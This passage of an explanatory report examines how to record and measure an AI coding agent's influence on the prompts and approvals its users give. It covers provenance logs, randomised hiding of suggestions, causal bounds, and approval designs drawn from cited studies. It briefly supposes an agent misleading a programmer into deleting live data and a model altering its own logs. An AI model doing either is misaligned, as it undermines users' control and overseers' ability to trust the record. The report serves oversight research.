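The published tests check whether the software works, for instance whether each of the three keys accepts a suggestion. They don't measure how often people accept suggestions or whether the record matches what people did. Code reviews led to fixes for faults in the logging for the right arrow key and for the web version. If the software fails to log one of the several ways to accept a suggestion, prompts accepted that way may look as though the user typed them.

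Qwen's notes describe this logging as telemetry, which is usage data that developers collect to monitor a product. They don't mention attaching the outcome to the prompt or passing it to the model. A company may therefore know how often its users accept suggestions, while the model and the user's employer can't identify which prompts were suggested.

### A record of the coding session

A provenance record for the programmer's afternoon could look like this, with the model's replies numbered in order:

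| Prompt entered | Model text shown just before | How the programmer entered it | Match in earlier model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The login page is slow. Find out why." | None | Typed | None |
| "Yes, add the cache." | Reply 1, ending with an offer to add a cache | Typed | Reply 1: the offer |
| "Run the tests." | Reply 2, then a suggestion in the prompt box | Accepted with Tab, sent unchanged with Enter | The suggestion: whole message |
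| "Do this", plus the plan | Reply 3, containing the plan | "Do this" typed, plan pasted | Reply 3: the whole plan |
| "Clear stale sessions too." | Reply 4, mentioning "stale sessions" | Typed | Reply 4: "stale sessions" |
| "Delete the old session table." | Reply 5 | Typed | None |

The record shows where the words in "Run the tests" and the pasted plan came from, and that the programmer typed "Do this". It cannot show whether the programmer would have run the tests anyway.

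The programmer typed "Yes, add the cache" straight after reading the model's offer to add one, so the model very probably supplied the idea, although the programmer might have been about to ask for a cache anyway. The evidence is weaker for "Clear stale sessions too", because many programmers use the term "stale sessions" on their own. Searching the programmer's older prompts would help. If they had used the term last month, the match with the model's reply could easily be a coincidence.

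The record does not help explain "Delete the old session table". The programmer typed both that and "The login page is slow", and neither matches any earlier text. The only difference is that the programmer had read five replies before asking to delete the table, and the record does not show which sentences made the table seem unused. An investigator could read all five replies to look for the cause, but someone who already knows that the table was in use will probably find a suspicious sentence in almost any long session.

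A simple summary could even make matters worse. If a company reported the percentage of each prompt that the user had typed, this prompt would score 100%, and an overseer might take that as a sign of the user's independent judgment.

### Suggestions the user saw but did not accept

A record of accepted text omits most of what a model shows its users. In CoAuthor, people asked for suggestions an average of 11.8 times per session, got five each time, and accepted one about 72% of the time. The average writer saw about 59 suggestions and accepted eight or nine. Lee and colleagues point out that writers can find inspiration in suggestions they dismiss, so the other 50 or so may still have affected the text. In the experiment on standardised testing, people who accepted none of the suggested words also shifted towards the model's opinion.

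Replies stay in the conversation, so it is easy to work out later which ones a user saw. Next-prompt suggestions are not kept there, so nobody can later check whether a typed prompt resembles one unless the application saves the suggestion's wording. Suppose the grey text had read "Clear expired logins" and the programmer had then typed "Clear stale sessions too". A record without the suggestion would not show that the model had just proposed the same thing.

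You also can't tell from a record of acceptances whether a user rejected a suggestion or never saw it. This matters for judging approvals, because someone who read "Run the tests" and instead typed "Stop and explain the last change" showed something about what they want.

Some coding tools already record part of this. GitLab, which makes software for managing code, counts how many code suggestions its users see, accept and reject (GitLab's *Code suggestions*). According to an older version of its documentation, *Code Suggestions data usage*, GitLab also measured how long each suggestion stayed on screen. Duration is useful because many completions disappear before anyone could read them, as Agarwal and colleagues found. But these counts do not preserve the wording of the suggestions.

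The prompt logs of Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, contain the text of inline suggestions that the user accepted, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. An overseer would need the text of every suggestion and how long the user could see it. Even that record would not show whether the user read the suggestions.

### Showing the labels to users and models

Suggestions from the model appear in grey, but normally turn black to match the user's own text once accepted. For *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built a writing tool that works this way and tested it with 176 people. For half of them, the tool adapted its suggestions to a sample of their earlier writing. These people included about five percentage points more AI text than the others, yet their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale. People can therefore feel more ownership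 of a text even when the model has written more of it. Zindulka and colleagues found that users' memory of where text came from also becomes unreliable within about a week. A stored label would still show which parts came from the model.

Some agents already give the model labels that show where a prompt came from. OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, labels a prompt that one agent sends to another agent's session. The prompt keeps the role label "user" because model providers' systems expect it, but OpenClaw stores a field with the message recording that it came from another session. OpenClaw also begins the text with a marker that includes "isUser=false" and names the source session. It adds the same marker to older messages that have only the stored field, so the model sees their origin when it rereads the conversation.

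Claude Code's label for messages from other sessions also names the sending session. If a subagent (a helper that the main agent started) wrote the message, the text identifies the subagent (Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*).

Both labels separate messages sent by agents from messages sent by people, so neither identifies a suggestion that a person accepted and sent. An application could use the same method to mark such a prompt as "suggested by the model, accepted unchanged after one second". The model could then treat the prompt as permission to run the tests but as weak evidence of what the programmer generally prefers. Nobody has tested how models respond to such a label. It might have no effect, or it might lead to so many confirmation requests that users stop reading them.

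### Personal data in the record

Keystroke logs record a person's typing rhythm as well as the finished prompt. Typing rhythms are distinctive enough that some security systems use them to confirm who is at the keyboard, so deleting the name from a log does not make it anonymous. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats behavioural characteristics as biometric data if technical processing of them can identify a person.

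A log as detailed as CoAuthor's also preserves whatever the writer deletes. If a programmer pastes a password into the prompt box by mistake, or types an angry sentence about a manager, and deletes it before pressing Enter, it stays in the log even though the model never receives it. Employees who know this may start drafting their prompts elsewhere and pasting them in, which would make the record less useful.

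An application can avoid much of this by labeling the prompt on the user's own computer and storing only the labels and the final prompt. Without the keystrokes, nobody could later look for retyping or correct a mistaken label. Recording what the model showed is less intrusive than recording what the user typed, though a suggestion can still reveal what someone is working on.

Combining the data protects people too, but it makes the record useless for investigating a particular approval. GitLab's older documentation describes collecting usage data in aggregated or de-identified form. GitLab's current analytics can group usage counts by user and display each person's name. A manager could use this to find people who accept almost everything, or to rank staff by how much they use the tool.

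### Protecting the record from changes

A provenance record is useful as evidence only if the people and programs it describes cannot quietly alter it. Hoque and colleagues deliberately allowed such changes in HaLLMark because they designed it to help writers disclose their use of AI, not to enforce rules. In a coding session, the model may also be able to change a log stored on the same computer, even by accident while tidying up a folder. Logs can also change during ordinary maintenance. For example, OpenClaw sometimes rewrites stored conversations to repair damaged lines, although it backs up the original first.

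One common protection links the entries together with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

code for entry n = hash(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

If someone changes the third entry from "accepted suggestion" to "typed", its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all the codes, so the application has to keep a copy of the latest code somewhere they cannot reach, such as a separate server. The copy exposes later changes, but not entries that were wrong from the start, as with the dictated text that Grammarly labelled as pasted.

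### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary coding assistant is not normally one of them. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring of the system, both by its provider after release and by the organisations that use it. The provider and those organisations must each keep any logs they control for at least six months.

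None of this explicitly covers where a user's input came from. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and the identities of the people who checked the result. They don't have to include how anyone entered the data or what the system had suggested to them.

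A regulator could still argue that the general rule sometimes covers suggestions. Suppose a recruitment system drafts the reviewer's next instruction, such as "Reject the remaining applicants", and reviewers usually accept. Whether a reviewer wrote the instruction or accepted it seems relevant to identifying risks. Article 14 supports this reading, because it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. But the Act does not explicitly require providers to record this difference, and a provider could plausibly comply by logging only the instruction, the time and the result.

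The Act also requires providers to make AI-generated text detectable, with exceptions such as tools that only assist with standard editing. This requirement does not oblige an application to record that a user later sent that text back as a prompt.

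## Measuring influence that leaves no copied words

A text detector and an entry log would both attribute "Delete the old session table" to the programmer, but the programmer might not have sent it without reading the model's replies. To detect that kind of influence, researchers have to compare the prompt with what the programmer would have sent without reading them.

### Comparing a prompt with its alternative

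Model output influences a prompt if the user would otherwise have sent a different prompt, or none. By this definition, an accepted suggestion has no influence if the user was about to type the same thing.

What the programmer would otherwise have typed depends on which alternative replies we consider. If the replies had never mentioned logins, the programmer might have forgotten about the session table. If they had explained that the table still held the original records, the programmer might have asked for a backup. A researcher has to choose one alternative and decide which differences in the prompt matter, since "Drop the old session table" would be the same request in other words.

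Nobody can observe both the prompt a programmer typed after reading a model's replies and the prompt they would have typed without reading them. Repeating the session would not reveal the second prompt, because the programmer has already read the replies. Asking the programmer is also unreliable, because most people in the essay experiments denied being influenced even though a comparison between groups showed that they had been.

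Some users say that the model influenced them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, attributed an action that a user regretted to the AI only if the user made the connection, as in "You convinced me to have that conversation and I wish I hadn't". This rule avoids blaming the AI for unrelated decisions, but it misses users who were influenced and didn't notice or mention it.

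### Hiding suggestions at random

Researchers can't see what the same person would type next both with and without a suggestion, but they can compare two similar groups. Suppose a coding agent writes the suggestion "Deploy the new version", which would publish a programmer's changes to a website. The software shows the suggestion to a random half of 2,000 users and hides it from the rest. Researchers then count the users in each group whose next prompt asks for a deployment, including those who type the request in their own words.

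Suppose 12% of users ask for a deployment when they see the suggestion and 7% when they don't. The suggestion has raised the rate by five percentage points. If 1,000 users saw it, 120 asked for a deployment, and about 70 of them would have asked anyway, because users were assigned to the two groups at random.

If the suggestion never puts anyone off, those 70 people are all among the 120 who asked. The other 50, or 42%, would not have asked without it. But some people who were about to deploy might see the suggestion and think again. If it put off 20 of the 70, only 50 of the 120 requests would have happened anyway, and the suggestion would have caused the other 70, or 58%. The share can therefore be higher than 42% but not lower:

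share of requests caused by the suggestion ≥ (12% − 7%) ÷ 12% ≈ 42%

This bound comes from *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000), which proves that no tighter bound is possible without further data or assumptions. The bound does not account for sampling error. With 1,000 users in each group, the 95% interval for the 42% runs from about 23% to 56%.

The 42% describes the group and not any one request. It doesn't mean that each request was 42% the model's doing, or that a particular programmer had a 42% chance of being influenced. Knowing more about the users can make the figure more informative, as in this invented breakdown:

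| Users | Requests with suggestion | Requests without it | Minimum share caused by suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 per group who had deployed before | 70 | 70 | 0% |
| 500 per group who had not | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| All 1,000 per group | 120 | 70 | 42% |

Here, the suggestion would have caused nearly all the requests from first-time deployers, while those from experienced deployers might all have happened anyway. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops more general ways to narrow such bounds using what is already known about causes.

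Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone legally responsible for harm if an exposure more than doubled its risk, because the exposure then probably caused any given case. The suggestion increased deployment requests by a factor of only 1.7, so this comparison could not show that the suggestion probably caused a particular request.

Counting accepted suggestions would give a different answer. If 90 of the 120 people pressed Tab, this method would attribute 90 requests to the suggestion, although many of those people may have been about to ask. This is a familiar problem with product recommendations in online shops. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) concluded that recommendations had caused only about a quarter of the clicks on them, and that the rest came from people who would have visited the product's page anyway.

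### Making the comparison fair

The software has to generate the suggestion for both groups and then hide it from one. Otherwise, researchers would be comparing moments when the model identified a deployment as the obvious next step with moments when it did not. Ordinary logs have this problem. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that chatbots personalise what they show, so people who see different content also differ in what they asked for. Claude Code adds another difference by showing fewer suggestions to people who leave many unused.

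Conversations also diverge once they start. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical experiment that randomly assigns people to a rude chatbot. A therapist might calm it down, while an internet troll would make it ruder. The experiment measures the effect of being assigned to the chatbot, but not the effect of having a rude conversation. Similarly, researchers who hide a suggestion on the third turn can compare everyone's requests on the tenth turn. They can't fairly compare only the people whose conversations had reached the session table by then, because the suggestion may have affected who got there.

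Hiding some suggestions may change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make financial decisions with an AI that gave advice on either every decision or only some. When advice was sometimes missing, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received, while those who felt less expert tended to accept less. The researchers had told participants that the AI advised selectively, whereas users of a coding agent might not notice a hidden suggestion. Even so, results from an experiment that hides some suggestions may not apply to a product that always shows them.

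In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, the closest experiment with programmers, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned teams of computer science students to one of three chatbots in a four-month study. One suggested follow-up questions and better prompts, another gave the model extra background about the project, and the third did neither. Students averaged 3.3 prompts per conversation with the suggestions and 3.1 with the plain chatbot, a difference that was not significant.

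Students with suggestions said they wanted to generate code in 44% of conversations, compared with 30% for students with the plain chatbot. However, the share was even higher with extra background and no suggestions, so the suggestions may not explain the difference. The analysis covered only 64 students in about 25 teams, so a few keen users could have produced the difference.

Researchers need far larger experiments to detect changes in rare requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 12% and 7%, they need about 540 users per group. If a suggestion raised the rate of requests to delete a database table from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 users per group for the same chance of detecting it.

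Hiding suggestions would not explain why a user typed "Delete the old session table", because no suggestion proposed it. Researchers would have to vary the model's replies instead. They could tell half of the users that the cache now handles logins, and the other half that it holds copies of records in the session table. The difference in deletion requests between the two groups would show the effect of the wording. But researchers can only test wordings they have thought of, and they may not suspect the sentence that misled a user in a real session.

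### Recording what the user wanted first

Another method is to record what a user wants before the model replies, then compare their later prompts with that record. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on workers who received AI recommendations, used this approach because a worker who agrees with a recommendation may have reached the same answer independently. If the worker has already recorded a different answer, the researchers can see the change.

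Wittig and colleagues had students select an aim, such as generating or debugging code, before each conversation. Two researchers then checked the prompts in 135 conversations. About a quarter of conversations began with a prompt that did not match the stated aim, before the chatbot had written anything. Among conversations that departed from the aim, the first mismatch was typically in the second prompt, just after the first reply.

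A mismatch is weak evidence of influence, because people may pick an aim carelessly or need an explanation of the code they have just received. Researchers need a comparison group to separate these causes from the model's influence. Wittig and colleagues found no significant difference in mismatches between their three groups, but all three had a chatbot that answered their questions. Their categories were also broad, so a student could stay in "generate code" while the replies completely changed what the code was for.

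A programmer could write a more useful record by stating the aim in a sentence, such as "Make the login page faster without losing any data". "Add the cache" fits that aim, but "Delete the old session table" might conflict with it. The record would give an overseer a reason to ask why the programmer changed course, though it would not show the reason for the change.

Writing down a judgment before seeing an AI's does not prevent the AI from influencing the final answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final answer. In the final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's own had a weight of 0.55, so pathologists typically moved nearly halfway towards the AI's estimate. They did so whether it made them more accurate or less.

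People may also move towards advice they doubt. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked investment options before and after an AI's recommendation. Those who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved most towards it, partly because they had more room to move, but they also rated its advice as less sound. A user's low opinion of a model's advice is therefore not good evidence that they ignored it.

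### When a changed aim shows learning

A programmer who only wanted a faster login page may learn from the model that expired sessions are slowing it down, and reasonably ask to clear them. If the model's explanation were false, the prompt would depart from the recorded aim in the same way. Neither a recorded aim nor a five-point difference in requests therefore shows whether the model has taught people something or misled them.

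When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether people get closer to it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants moved towards considerations that an AI had raised, and using the AI also made them more accurate on objective tasks. To study an AI's suggestion to deploy, researchers could use test projects, some ready to publish and others with a serious fault. If the suggestion increased deployment requests only for the ready projects, it would be helping people notice that they had finished. If it increased requests equally for both, people would be following it without checking.

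This doesn't work for preferences, such as whether a tidy database is worth an afternoon's work. The programmer might be glad that the model had changed their mind, but the model may have influenced that opinion too.

Agents usually have to act on the new aim anyway. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests whether agents follow the user's latest instructions and counts acting on a dropped goal as a failure. That makes sense when a user has switched programming languages. In this test, though, the changes are built into the tasks, so the agent's replies can't have caused them. With real users, an agent could follow a changed aim for reversible work, but point out the change before deleting anything.

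### Approvals without a suggested answer

Measuring influence across thousands of users won't protect a programmer who is about to delete live data. Some approval designs try to get a judgment that the model has influenced less, but they take effort, so they suit only actions with serious consequences. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) found that even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kinds of action without close review. They propose that agents confirm the developer's intent before acting, but leave testing this to future studies.

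One design asks people to decide before they see the model's answer. Experiments on *cognitive forcing*, or making people think before they can rely on advice, give some idea of how well this works. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people tried to identify the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some saw its answer immediately. Others had to either make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it.

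When the AI was wrong, these obstacles reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the obstacles recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, people with the AI still did better than those without it.

Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI's help. Those who saw its conclusions from the start reported 71% of the problems it flagged, compared with 65% for those who first made a provisional diagnosis. The second group changed only 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with the AI. This group did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, so the two groups' overall accuracy was almost the same.

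An agent could ask "What should happen to the old session table?" without proposing an answer, but by then the programmer has already read five replies suggesting that nothing uses it. Hiding the final recommendation removes only the latest part of the model's influence. There don't seem to be any experiments on how much hiding it would improve approvals of an agent's actions.

### Approvals in the user's own words

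A tool could also require programmers to explain an action before approving it. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested written justifications with 129 students who had each drafted a data analysis proposal. Each student received eight AI suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed, and accepted or rejected each one. A randomly chosen half also had to write a reason for every decision.

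| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% |

Under the earlier approval calculation, the likelihood ratio rose from about 1.2 to 2.1. This is a large improvement for such a simple requirement, but many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some repeated the AI's own arguments. Having to write a reason may have helped mainly by slowing them down.

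Questions about an agent's plan have been less successful. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some were asked to identify the plan's assumptions, some to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some to do both. People asked about assumptions missed fewer errors than those asked about changes, but none of the three versions reduced missed errors significantly compared with asking nothing.

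Neither experiment tested restating an action, which requires people to say what they are approving and not just why. A restatement could expose a misunderstanding, such as when the programmer writes "Remove expired sessions" but the command would delete the whole table. It would not correct a false belief that came from the model. The programmer could sincerely write "Delete the session table, because nothing uses it", and writing this in their own words might strengthen the belief. But the reason would be on record, and someone could check it by searching the code.

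### Asking someone who has not read the conversation

A second person helps only if they don't share the first person's source of error. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which crews were as prone as individuals to trusting automation too much. Expertise isn't enough to prevent such errors either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a suggestion presented as an AI's was right, but only 46% when it was wrong.

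Breast screening provides evidence on whether people judge differently when they can see an earlier judgment. In England, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.1 million screenings. In about a third of them, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. For women attending their first screening, second readers agreed with a decision to recall 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% when they couldn't.

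The screening centres had not chosen at random whether to hide the first reader's decision from the second. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when their decision would be hidden, although hiding it could not have influenced them, so some of the difference must come from the centres or the women they screened. Overall cancer detection was about the same either way, but Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which the screening programme detected 83% of cancers when it hid the first decision and 76% when it did not.

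Independent judgments also add false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, a separate second reader found 82 cancers that the first had missed but recalled another 612 women to do so. A colleague who knows nothing about a coding session would probably also object to some good actions.

To judge the deletion, the colleague would need the exact command, access to the code and database, and the programmer's original aim, but not the model's account of what the cache does. No experiments seem to have tested this kind of review for coding agents, although one would be simple to run. Researchers could randomly give some colleagues the full conversation and others only the facts about the action, then compare how many harmful actions each group approved.
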